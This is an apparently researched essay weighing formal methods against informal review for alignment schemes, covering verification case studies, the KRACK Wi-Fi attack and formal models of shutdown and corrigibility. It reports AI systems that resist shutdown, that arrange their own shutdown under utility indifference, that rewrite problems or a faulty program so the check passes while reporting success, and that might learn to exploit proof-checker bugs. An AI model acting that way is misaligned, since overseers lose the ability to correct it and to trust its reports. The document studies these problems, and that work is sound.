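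The difference probably wasn't luck. If 11 of the 17 teams were going to pass anyway, all six formal teams would be among them by chance only about 4% of the time. (An earlier paper by Sobel counts four formal teams, which would make it 9%, but Clarkson has said that six is correct.) The cause is much less clear. Berry and Tichy (2003), in *Comments on "Formal Methods Application"*, point out that the students chose their own curriculum. Those who chose formal methods had signed up for extra courses and for a harder version of another course, which sometimes met outside class hours. They may already have been keener or more able, and they certainly got more teaching.

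Sobel and Clarkson had relied on the two groups' similar scores on the ACT, a US college admissions test, to argue that the groups were comparable. But on a later test of analytic skill in computer science, the formal methods students answered 36% more questions correctly than the average student in their year. Berry and Tichy take this as a sign that the formal methods students were more talented from the start. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the students apparently took the test after the formal methods courses, and Sobel and Clarkson claimed that such courses improve problem solving.

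The comparison group is a bigger problem. None of its teams handed in a design diagram, and nobody recorded how they worked. Berry and Tichy suspect that some of them started coding without analyzing the problem at all. The experiment may therefore have compared a formal specification with no specification, and it does not show what a careful reader would have caught. Six test cases are also very few for a program that schedules elevators.

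In *Response to "Comments on 'Formal methods application'"* (2003), Sobel and Clarkson say that many of the supposed faults come from misunderstandings, and that others are inherent in an educational experiment. The second point is fair, since a university can't force students to take a formal methods course, and Berry and Tichy don't blame them for it. Berry and Tichy suggest teaching everyone formal methods, then randomly assigning teams to a formal or informal version of the task just before it starts. They would also record each team's time and run many automatically generated tests.

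Berry also suspected, more generally, that formal methods succeed largely because of the kind of people who volunteer to use them. Such people tend to be good at finding the heart of a problem and ignoring irrelevant details. This could explain some of the successes in security protocols and cloud systems too. Lowe, Zave and the Stuttgart researchers might have found flaws that others missed because they were unusually careful, whatever notation they used. The objection is weaker for DynamoDB, because the same engineer had already written detailed informal proofs of the design without noticing the bug.

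### An air traffic system

*Investigating the influence of formal methods* (Pfleeger and Hatton, 1997) examined a professionally built information system for air traffic controllers in London, with about 200,000 lines of code. The developers designed some modules informally and others with formal techniques: finite state machines, the specification language VDM, and CCS, a notation for processes that communicate with each other. According to Berry and Tichy, the study drew on over 3,000 fault reports from before delivery and 273 from afterward.

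Pfleeger and Hatton found no compelling evidence that formal design alone had produced better code than informal design, but they concluded that formal design combined with other techniques had produced very reliable software. By one count, the whole air traffic system they studied had about 0.75 faults per thousand lines of code on delivery, while comparable systems had nearly ten times as many. The project was also at least as productive as similar projects that used informal methods.

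These findings are compatible because the team had also written an abstract VDM model of what the system should do. If this model settled most of the difficult questions, the programmers working on informally designed modules would have benefited from it too. A comparison between modules would then measure only what formal *design* added to a formal specification that everyone already had.

The developers also didn't assign techniques to modules at random. They used CCS for the network that had to keep running when parts of it failed, which was probably one of the harder parts to get right. If the formally designed modules were harder on average, formal design could have helped even though the fault counts were similar. So this study is decent evidence against a large benefit from formal design alone, but it can't rule out a moderate one. It also can't show whether reviewers of the original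 requirements would have found the same problems without VDM.

### Model checking against testing

The US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored a more direct comparison, in which two independent teams checked part of Lockheed Martin's flight control software for an unmanned aircraft. This part decides what to do when redundant components disagree or fail. The aircraft runs a copy of it for each of ten control surfaces. One team turned the requirements into 62 properties and checked them with a model checker, using tools from the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota. The other team wrote tests from the same requirements.

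Model checking found 12 errors and testing found none. Both teams concluded that model checking was the more cost-effective way to find design errors. But the testers spent only about half as much time, and their work was not meant to be a comprehensive test program. Rockwell Collins was also evaluating tools it had helped build.

Of the 12 errors, three came from requirements that Lockheed Martin hadn't implemented yet, one was redundant, and two led to changes in the requirements. Lockheed Martin rated the severity of the remaining six, and none was severe enough to affect flight safety. But the errors tended to involve intermittent failures, or several failures at almost the same moment, and testers would have had great difficulty producing those combinations.

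In the project's second phase, which had no testing team, the model checking team examined software that calculates how far to move each control surface. The checker couldn't handle the software's floating-point numbers, so the team replaced them with integers. This lost some precision, so finding no errors would not have guaranteed anything about the real software. But the team could test any reported error against the original, and it found and corrected five errors. Alignment schemes that depend on rewards or probabilities might need similar approximations, which could reveal flaws even if they couldn't support a proof.

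The Rockwell Collins engineers also admit that they had no way of telling when they had checked enough properties. Testers can measure how much of a program their tests cover, but the engineers knew of no equivalent measure for a list of properties. Checking even a few properties revealed errors in their projects, and checking more revealed more. On one large cockpit display system, they checked 563 properties and corrected 98 errors in early versions of the design.

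In *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues at NASA ran a controlled experiment on software for a prototype Mars rover. They compared how well model checking, two other kinds of automated analysis, and ordinary testing found planted errors. They concluded that the advanced tools can outperform testing on concurrency errors, which depend on the order in which different parts of a program act. They also warned that their results don't generalize, because the experiment was so complicated to set up.

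All of these comparisons used software that testers could run. Most alignment proposals are closer to requirements documents, which people can only read and discuss. In one set of case studies, researchers formalized requirements for spacecraft software that responds to faults, and found errors that they thought conventional methods could not have detected. However, the formalization was incomplete in every case, and no second group reviewed the same requirements with conventional methods to test that claim.

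### What practitioners say

Surveys cover far more projects than the experiments do, and their results are mostly favorable. *Formal Methods: Practice and Experience* (Woodcock et al., 2009) collected information on 62 industrial projects. In 92% of cases, respondents said that formal methods had improved quality, and none said that quality had fallen. But the survey found its projects through the formal methods literature, mailing lists and personal contacts, so it was likely to miss people who tried formal methods once and gave up. The respondents had also worked on the projects, so they were partly judging their own work.

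Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) surveyed 216 professionals in Europe and North America for *Formal methods in dependable systems engineering*. Respondents intended to use formal methods more in future, though they found them hard to use. These answers are useful for predicting adoption, but they have little bearing on whether formal methods find flaws that reviewers miss, because people can intend to use a tool for other reasons, such as a customer or regulator wanting it.

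### How many errors reviewers find

Informal review is easier to measure on its own, by planting errors in a document and counting how many the reviewers report. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, did this with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each reviewer was due to receive three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers found 2.6 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

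Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned the reviewers to in-person training, a self-teaching package or no training, and the training made little difference. Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and concluded only that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

So a typical reviewer missed about 70% of the major errors. That sounds damning, but journals use more than one reviewer, and a published design may have hundreds of readers. If each reviewer independently had a 30% chance of noticing each error, five reviewers would between them find

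$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

of the errors. The trouble is that some errors are much easier to notice than others. Suppose that each reviewer has a 55% chance of spotting an obvious error and a 5% chance of spotting a subtle one, and that half the errors are of each kind. The average is still 30%. But five reviewers would now find about 98% of the obvious errors and only 23% of the subtle ones, or 60% overall. Even 20 reviewers would miss more than a third of the subtle errors.

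The real reviewers found some errors much more often than others. They most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which over 60% of those who recommended rejection pointed out. An average detection rate therefore can't show how many flaws would survive further review. Designs that experts have already accepted should contain mostly subtle flaws, since earlier readers will have removed many of the obvious ones. Formal methods could add the most to the review of these designs, provided that the flaws are subtle because they involve long or unlikely sequences of events. A wrong assumption about human behavior might be just as hard to find with a model checker as by reading.

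How well medical reviewers find flaws is also only a rough guide to how well alignment researchers would. The medical reviewers were looking for mistakes in how a study was carried out, while someone reviewing a debate scheme has to imagine what a capable AI system might do to win.

### What agreement between experts measures

This section has no comparable error-detection figure for alignment schemes, but the *TASTE* study shows how experienced safety researchers judge research proposals. Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, before and after discussing it in pairs.

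Because the researchers often disagreed, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers, who hadn't discussed the proposals with that person, preferred the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

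The human figure is fairly uncertain because it comes from 85 of the pairs, and these aren't independent, since the same few dozen proposals appear repeatedly. The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or six minutes of reading and four of discussion per proposal. A commenter on the forum post by Baig and colleagues objected that this isn't enough time to form a considered opinion. Someone reviewing an alignment scheme for a journal would presumably take longer.

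A more basic problem is that the 77% agreement rate doesn't measure how well experts find flaws. Even high agreement wouldn't show that a scheme is sound, because reviewers can all miss the same flaw, as they did for 17 years with the Needham–Schroeder protocol. Agreement also falls when one reviewer finds a real flaw that the others overlook, even though the review has worked.

The reasons for disagreement are more informative. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to classify the cause of each disagreement. The last column of the table is a judgment about whether an exact specification would have helped.

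| Cause of disagreement | Share | Would an exact specification help? |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Often |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Yes |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Perhaps |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | No |
| They had different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize | 23% | Only by making the assumption explicit |
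| They gave different weight to importance, tractability or novelty | 21% | No |
| Other reasons | 19% | Unclear |

On this reading, more precise writing might remove up to about a quarter of the disagreements, and some of that improvement wouldn't need a formal language. A larger share came from different expectations and priorities. If two people disagree about whether a model will behave the same way after deployment, a proof assistant can't resolve the disagreement. A specification could still show that the scheme depends on the answer, a dependence that may be left unstated in a prose proposal.

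The proposals were also plans for experiments, whereas an alignment scheme includes a claim about what will happen if developers follow it. More of the disagreement about a scheme might therefore be over questions that a specification could settle, but the table can't show how much more.

Models can look considerably better when they are scored against results instead of opinions. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems and measured how efficiently they chose experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempt in less than half the computing time. It is newer than the models in the *TASTE* study, and choosing experiments one at a time is a different task from judging a written plan. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a low score on *TASTE* as proof of poor research judgment, since the models might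 be wrong about the proposals or might just disagree with ten particular people.

One advantage of formal methods is that when a model checker finds a counterexample trace, reviewers can follow it step by step and see the property fail, so they don't have to decide whose judgment to trust. They may still argue, as Needham did, about the narrower question of whether the property or the threat model was reasonable.

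### A feasible comparison

A study comparing formal specification of alignment schemes with an equal amount of rereading could combine the better features of these experiments. As Berry and Tichy suggested for the elevator task, the organizers would train all participants first and then assign them to groups at random. If the specification writers had help from an AI system, the rereaders should have it too, or the experiment would partly measure the value of the AI.

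Such a study could start small. If rereading finds 30% of planted flaws, as in the *BMJ* study, and formal specification raises this to 50%, then by a standard calculation each group needs about 90 chances to find a flaw for an 80% probability of detecting the difference. Ten reviewers per group could provide these by looking for nine flaws each. The true number would be higher because reviewers vary in skill, so one person's results are not independent of each other, but 20 or 30 reviewers per group might be enough. Detecting a smaller benefit would require a much larger study.

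Choosing the flaws would be harder than finding the reviewers. The organizers can only plant flaws they have thought of, and they might favor the kind a model checker catches easily. Flaws that people missed in published schemes would be a fairer test, but experienced alignment researchers may already have read about them.

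## How verified designs have still failed

A fair comparison would also count the flaws that formal work misses. Reviewers may stop looking for flaws once someone announces a proof, so a proof that covers less than people think could make review worse.

### Details left out of the model

In the 1990s John Bull designed a protocol that sets up keys along a chain of people. Alice contacts Bob, Bob may contact Carol, and so on, until somebody contacts a trusted server. The server generates one key for each pair of neighbors and sends the keys back down the chain in an encrypted bundle. In *Mechanized Proofs for a Recursive Authentication Protocol*, Paulson (1997) used Isabelle to prove that if two neighbors are honest, only they and the server can learn the key they share. The proof covers chains of any length and holds even if other people in the chain are dishonest.

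Paulson's model treated encryption as a basic operation that nobody can break. Bull's design avoided encryption, according to Paulson, to get around American export controls. It hid each key by combining it with a hash value using exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that outputs 1 wherever two bit strings differ. Paulson had no way to reason about XOR, thought this part of the design rather silly, and verified what seemed to be the real protocol.

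Hiding a key this way is safe if the hash value is secret and the server uses it only once. But the server used the same hash value $h$ for both of Bob's keys, so it sent $K_{AB} \oplus h$ and $K_{BC} \oplus h$. Both pass through Carol, who already knows $K_{BC}$. Anything combined with itself by XOR cancels out, so Carol can compute

$$(K_{AB} \oplus h) \oplus (K_{BC} \oplus h) \oplus K_{BC} = K_{AB}.$$

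Only Alice, Bob and the server should know this key. In a longer chain, one dishonest member can recover every key from the run in the same way. Peter Ryan and Steve Schneider found the attack and called it a cautionary tale in *An attack on a recursive authentication protocol* (1998). Paulson described the attack in the same paper as the proof. To prevent it, the server only needs to use a different hash value for the second key.

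Paulson says in the paper that the attack doesn't contradict the proof, and suggests that people might prove encryption methods correct separately from the protocols that use them. Looking back, Paulson is more pessimistic and says that correctness properties don't seem to compose in security. Separate proofs could have worked here if somebody had written down exactly what the protocol needed, which was an encryption method that stays secure when the server hides two keys for the same person in the same run. Bull's method was secure for only one key.

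The formal work also led Paulson to fix a flaw in Bull's version. Bob could tell the two keys apart only by their order of arrival, which an attacker could change. Paulson added the other person's name to each encrypted message, and Bull accepted the change.

A gap in a Wi-Fi security proof had much wider consequences. Under WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks, a device and an access point exchange four messages to confirm that they share a secret and to derive a new key. The device then encrypts each packet using the key and a counter. This is safe only if the device never reuses a counter value with the same key.

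He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005) published a proof of this handshake in a formal logic. It covers two properties: the key stays secret, and the device and the access point are who they claim to be. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 without violating either property. Their attack, KRACK, goes as follows:

1. The device receives message 3, installs the key, sets the counter to zero and replies with message 4.
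2. The attacker blocks message 4. Meanwhile the device starts sending encrypted data, and the counter rises.
3. The access point has received no reply, so it sends message 3 again.
4. The device installs the same key again, which resets the counter to zero.
5. The device encrypts new data with counter values it has already used, and the attacker can now decrypt some of the traffic.

The attacker never learns the key and can't impersonate anyone during the handshake, so the 2005 theorem is still true. The model didn't include the moment when a device installs the key. As with the Needham–Schroeder proof, a machine check would presumably have found no error. According to the 2005 abstract, the proof holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies", although the attack depends on how the access point recovers from a lost message. Vanhoef (2017) lists other Wi-Fi handshakes with the same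 weakness.

Cryptographers had also proved that the encryption was secure as long as counter values never repeated. In Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), Matthew Green argues that people had studied the handshake and the encryption closely, but apparently nobody had studied them together. Green thinks this is because the combination has too many cases for people to reason about. A commenter countered that joining the proofs would have been easy if the standards committee had required it. Green also blames the standard, which was hard for outsiders to obtain and didn't formally describe the states of the handshake.

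Vanhoef found this attack through informal review. While finishing another paper, he looked again at some familiar OpenBSD code and wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. But informal review did not produce a reliable fix. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a repair, the standards body adopted a slightly different one, and in 2018 the two researchers found ways around both.

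*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) presents the first model detailed enough to show these attacks. The model gives the attacker the key whenever a device encrypts two different messages with the same key and counter value. The attacks appear in the model when the repairs are left out. Using about 70 lemmas, the researchers proved that two of the proposed repairs are enough to keep the keys secret: a device must not reset the counter of a key that is already installed, and it must delete the shared group key before entering a sleep mode. The model still simplifies the standard, for example by assuming that a single thread never runs two kinds of handshake in parallel. The researchers knew which detail to add because Vanhoef had already found the attack.

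### Mistakes in the code around the proof

A proof about a program usually stops where the program meets the network, the disk and the rest of the computer. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep identical copies of a service on several machines. Chapar stores data and promises that anyone who sees the effect of a change can also see its cause. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

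| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The protocol itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

(One passage in the paper speaks of four bugs in the tools, but the list has three.)

Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the environment it ran in. Chapar's algorithm was designed for a reliable network, but the code used UDP, a network protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. In one test, client A stored "NA" under a key and then replaced it with "Request". Client B read the request and wrote "Reply" under another key. The network then delivered A's first update a second time, and a server reapplied it. Client C could see the reply, but found "NA" in place of the request.

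Verdi had a more ordinary mistake. It saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but emptied the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data.

Another failure occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified program. If one machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader ran out of stack memory while building a list of everything that machine had missed. The recovering machine could then crash each new leader in turn and bring down the whole system. The proof didn't limit how much memory the program could use.

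Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the feature that stops it from executing the same request twice. The altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require the feature. The developers said they had known about this and didn't consider it a bug, since their definition of correctness left handling duplicates to the application. This resembles Needham's defense, but Fonseca's team hadn't at first realized that the guarantee was missing, and other users could make the same mistake.

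The most alarming bug was in NuBuild, the program that ran IronFleet's verifier on each file. If the underlying prover crashed, NuBuild reported success, even for a program that asserted something false. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries. NuBuild could therefore have reported that a program was verified when the prover had checked nothing.

The zero in the first row of the table is good evidence for formal verification, because Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs. One year of bug reports for four unverified systems, including ZooKeeper, contained 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, while the verified systems were prototypes. The results still suggest that the proofs removed most of the bugs they were meant to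 remove, and that those remaining were mostly in a few hundred lines of connecting code. In an alignment scheme, the connecting code would include the software that collects people's judgments and turns them into training rewards.

### Wrong specifications and proofs

Cryspen, a company that develops partly verified cryptographic software, has been in a public dispute over what its proofs cover. Its library libcrux implements ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standardized forms of Kyber and Dilithium. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi began a series of criticisms on February 5, 2026, with Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography*, which quotes Cryspen as offering "the highest level of assurance".

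*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and another Cryspen library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these, a byte-order error, caused decryption failures in Signal. Another could make the software reuse a nonce after a counter grew too large, which is dangerous for the same reason as in KRACK.

The other four were in specifications and proofs:

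| Algorithm | Error |
|---|---|
| ML-KEM | The specification used a wrong constant when decompressing data |
| ML-KEM | The specification left out a required mathematical transformation |
| ML-KEM | A proof about converting data to bytes was false |
| ML-DSA | A wrong specification of multiplication made proofs about a fast Intel version unsound |

The ML-DSA error is the most instructive because the proofs took some facts about the processor's operations as axioms, and a proof checker doesn't verify axioms.

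Karthikeyan Bhargavan, a co-founder of Cryspen and the first author of the PQXDH analysis, replied on February 12 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code." Bhargavan already knew of two recent bugs in libcrux, both in unverified parts, and took personal responsibility for one of them. Kobeissi published *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* the same day, according to the list of posts in Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026). More bugs in ML-DSA followed on February 17. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counted sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects by April, and Kobeissi last revised the paper about the two libraries on June 25. Bhargavan's reply came before most of this evidence, so it doesn't answer all of it.

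The claim might be true in a narrow sense, because Kobeissi places the four errors in specifications and proofs. But a customer wants to know whether the software does the right thing, and a proof against a wrong specification can't establish that. Bhargavan acknowledges that specifications can be wrong. HACL*, an older library that Bhargavan worked on, has 135,000 lines of C and assembly code generated from verified sources. In nine years, its developers twice had to correct the specifications and then change the code and proofs to match. Bugs in the small unverified parts were more common.

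Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed significantly in how they managed these failures, including whether they documented the limits of the proofs, reran the proofs automatically and told users clearly what was covered. This suggests that the failures aren't limited to one company and that good practice can make them less misleading.

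Bhargavan says Cryspen documents which modules it has verified and reruns the proofs before accepting any change. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a critical commentary, says only 58.4% of the deployed ML-KEM code has its proofs checked. Both could be true, since Cryspen could rerun every proof it has without having proofs for all its code. The commentary also quotes Bhargavan as admitting that the company "did not do great" with its security advisories.

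*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines Cryspen's tool for translating Rust programs into a language suited to proof. It gives five examples in which a program has a security gap but still passes its tests, and the tool translates it without warnings. In some of them, the translated model behaves differently from the program, so a proof about the model might not hold for the program that people run. The examples show what this method can miss, but not how often real developers make such mistakes.

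### Misformalized theorems

A theorem usually has no running program to test, so a misformalization may be harder to notice. Some misformalizations come from small conventions. In Lean, natural numbers can't be negative, so subtracting 5 from the natural number 3 gives 0, and $(3-5)+5$ equals 5 rather than 3. An author who forgets this can write a statement that looks right but doesn't mean what they intended.

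AI systems have also solved versions of open problems that were easier than the ones mathematicians cared about. In November 2025 Aristotle, the tool that zkSecurity used, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a list of Paul Erdős's questions. The problem starts with a set of whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, that satisfies a certain condition. It asks whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of those numbers, using each power of a given number at most once.

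The Lean version allowed the zeroth power, which is always 1, so each number in the set provides a spare 1 and gaps are much easier to fill. In a 1996 paper, Erdős and three colleagues had asked a harder question, which Aristotle's proof didn't answer. In their version, the sum can't use the smallest powers and the numbers in the set have no common factor. The Lean statement was still a reasonable reading of a later note by Erdős, which was ambiguous about the smallest power. The proof was correct, but the announcement that an open problem had been solved was easy to misunderstand.

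AI systems can also change the statement they are asked to prove. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, quoted in Thomas (2026), Derek Jones warns that a language model may rewrite a problem to make it easier to prove without showing that the new problem is equivalent to the old one. Lean can't detect this because it checks only the formal statement it receives. Similarly, when proof engineers asked an early version of Google's Gemini to test a deliberately faulty sorting program, it rewrote the program correctly, tested the new version and reported that it passed.

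This argument is strongest when an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof. If a person writes and locks the definitions and the theorem, the AI can't make the problem easier by changing them, but the person still has to get them right.

Software can help compare a formal statement with the original, but it can't yet replace reading the statement. *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 1* (Vu, Nguyen and Luong, 2026) describes an AI system that judges whether a Lean statement matches the original, corrects the statement, locates any error and assigns that error to one of 28 categories. Its judgments scored 0.73 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Its score for the whole task was 0.34.

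A verified design could also fail because of a bug in the proof checker. In early 2026 the public issue tracker for Agda, a proof assistant like Lean, listed 74 closed and 9 open reports about ways to prove something false. Such bugs are usually obscure, and a person who wants a correct proof is unlikely to hit one by accident. The risk is greater if developers reward an AI system whenever the checker accepts its proof, because training could teach the system to exploit a bug.

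### Practices that reduce these failures

One precaution that takes little effort is to prove a sanity lemma, a simple statement that should be true if the specification means what its author intended. Before proving that Bull's protocol kept keys secret, Paulson proved that runs with up to three people could finish. If a mistake in the model had prevented anyone from ever receiving a key, the secrecy theorem could have been true even if the real protocol leaked keys.

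Authors can also prove that a theorem's assumptions can all hold at once, ideally by giving a realistic example. Attempting this would expose contradictory axioms like Gödel's. For the clock algorithm, checking the definition of a good clock against a perfect clock would have revealed the error that Young found. But such an example doesn't show that the real system meets the assumptions.

Fonseca and colleagues tested specifications with a tool that disables random parts of a program and checks whether verification still succeeds. The tool rediscovered the missing requirement in IronFleet, though for one function it needed about 8,000 attempts on average. They exposed the same gap more directly by proving that the specification allowed a counter to reach any value after a single operation. They recommend that someone other than the specification's author write such tests. A second, independently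 written specification is a stronger check, because two people are less likely to omit the same requirement, although they may still share a mistaken assumption.

Fonseca and colleagues tested the connecting code by simulating lost and duplicated messages, interrupted disk writes and operating system errors. Together with their tests of specifications and tools, these tests automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Checks can also continue while a system is running. A Wi-Fi device, for example, can check whether a key is already installed before resetting its counter, which prevents the main KRACK attack even if nobody has modeled the retransmission that causes it.

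| Kind of failure | Example | Practices that reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The model omits an important detail | Bull's protocol; KRACK | State what each simplified part must guarantee; confirm that the model shows known attacks when the repairs are removed; check critical assumptions at run time |
| Code around the proof is wrong | Verdi and Chapar | Test the connecting code with faults; monitor memory use; compare the running system with the specification |
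| The specification is wrong or incomplete | libcrux; IronFleet | Have a second person write a specification independently; prove sanity lemmas; damage the program and confirm that verification fails |
| The proof or tool is unsound | libcrux; NuBuild | List and test every axiom; rerun proofs after each change; confirm that the tool rejects a false statement |
| The theorem is not the one intended | Erdős problem 124 | Have a person write and lock the statement; prove that its assumptions can be met; test it on simple cases |

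## Formal models of shutdown, deference and learning from feedback

Researchers have found flaws in several alignment schemes by describing parts of them in exact mathematics. A flaw found this way is only weak evidence for the value of formal models if people had already pointed it out in prose. The proofs about shutdown, deference and human feedback are all on paper, and nobody seems to have published machine-checked versions. They are therefore evidence about the value of stating a scheme exactly, but not about the value of checking it by machine.

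### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

An AI system with almost any goal can usually achieve more of it by continuing to run, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had made this argument in prose before Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues tried to remove the incentive mathematically in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted an agent that obeys a shutdown button, doesn't interfere with the button, builds only machines that also obey it, and otherwise does its job.

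Their agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The programmers supply one function for normal work, $U_N$, and another that rewards a safe shutdown, $U_S$. The agent acts once, the programmers press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again.

The obvious way to combine the two functions is to pay the agent a fixed amount for shutting down. Suppose that normal work is worth 10 and that the programmers will press the button half the time. The agent can interfere with the button at a cost of 1 unit of work, which makes a press either 10% or 90% likely. Its expected utility is then:

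| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | **8.6** | 5.4 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | **14.4** |

If the payoff for being shut down is too low, the agent blocks the shutdown button. If it is too high, the agent tries to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems arise in general. The right payoff also changes over time, since an agent that wins the lottery then has more to lose from a shutdown.

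Utility indifference is a scheme for adjusting the payoff automatically. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced it with the example of a guard who is ready to blow up an AI that misbehaves. A clever AI would try to control the guard or the explosives, unless it was indifferent to the explosion. In the 2015 version, $O$ is what the agent observes after its first action $a_1$, and the combined utility is

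$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid O \notin \text{Press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid O \in \text{Press}; a_1].$$

The term $f(a_1)$ compensates the agent for whatever it expects to lose from a shutdown. The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any work to change the chance of a press, which seems to be what the programmers wanted. However, Soares and colleagues also proved that this agent chooses its first action exactly as if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

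The agent can therefore gain by arranging its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it instead builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected utility given no press is then 10, and the compensation guarantees the agent the same amount after a press, so it builds the device. An agent that couldn't reach the button might do something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that people would press the button.

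The other consequence is that the agent has no incentive to make the machines it builds obey the shutdown button. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction equipment. If making the equipment obey the button takes even slightly more effort, the agent won't do it, however low $U_S$ is when the equipment keeps running, because the compensation offsets the low value.

| Requirement | Does utility indifference meet it? |
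|---|---|
| The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button | Yes |
| It has no incentive to prevent a press | No: it may remove a device that would press the button after good news |
| It has no incentive to cause a press | No: it may build a device that presses the button after bad news |
| Any agents it creates also obey the button | No |
| It otherwise maximizes $U_N$ | Yes, but as if a press were impossible |

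Soares and colleagues cite nobody who had noticed these problems in utility indifference before. They point out that philosophers had long criticized a rival theory of rational choice for recommending that people "manage the news", and the coin example has the same structure. The case is fairly good evidence for exact specification, because the problem is hard to see in the English description. The formula describes an agent that plans as if the button will never matter, whereas "indifferent to the button" sounds like an agent that leaves the button alone.

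One weakness in this evidence is that the problem with the construction equipment arises in a variant that Soares and colleagues, who included Armstrong, wrote themselves. Armstrong's own version avoids that problem, though its agent still acts on false beliefs and so takes bad gambles.

Later papers found that the details matter greatly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a simple version in which the agent learns its compensation only on reaching a state where somebody can press the button, and finds that the agent may still choose a route that avoids such states. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists conditions under which utility indifference works, including that the agent must remain able to obey a shutdown instruction whatever it did earlier. It notes that the agent may still build other agents that don't obey. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*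 (Holtman, 2019) gives a different construction and proves that it meets all five requirements under stated conditions.

### Thornley's theorems

The 2015 results apply to agents that maximize expected utility. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about a wider class of agents, using conditions on their preferences.

In the first theorem, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If it meets six conditions, such as having transitive preferences and thinking at least one step ahead, it will try to bring about whichever outcome it prefers. The theorem matters only if agents usually have a preference about being shut down, and the second theorem suggests that they do. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It may have a short or a long life and discover between zero and five facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer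 in lives of the same length. A short life can be paired with a long one in 36 ways. If the agent's preferences are complete, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. For example, if it is indifferent between three facts in a short life and two in a long one, it must prefer three in a long life to three in a short one.

Thornley's third theorem shows that the time and effort needed to interfere with a button won't always deter an agent. An agent patient enough to sacrifice something now for a larger gain later will also, in some cases, make a sacrifice now to control the button later, and more patient agents will sacrifice more.

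Thornley says these theorems confirm an earlier hypothesis, which Stuart Russell had put as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". They don't expose a new flaw. They are useful mainly because they list every condition the argument needs, so a designer can consider which one an agent could safely violate.

Thornley chose completeness. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, in which case any small improvement to one option would make the agent prefer it. People often have incomplete preferences. Someone who can't choose between pistachio and mint ice cream may still be unable to choose after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint.

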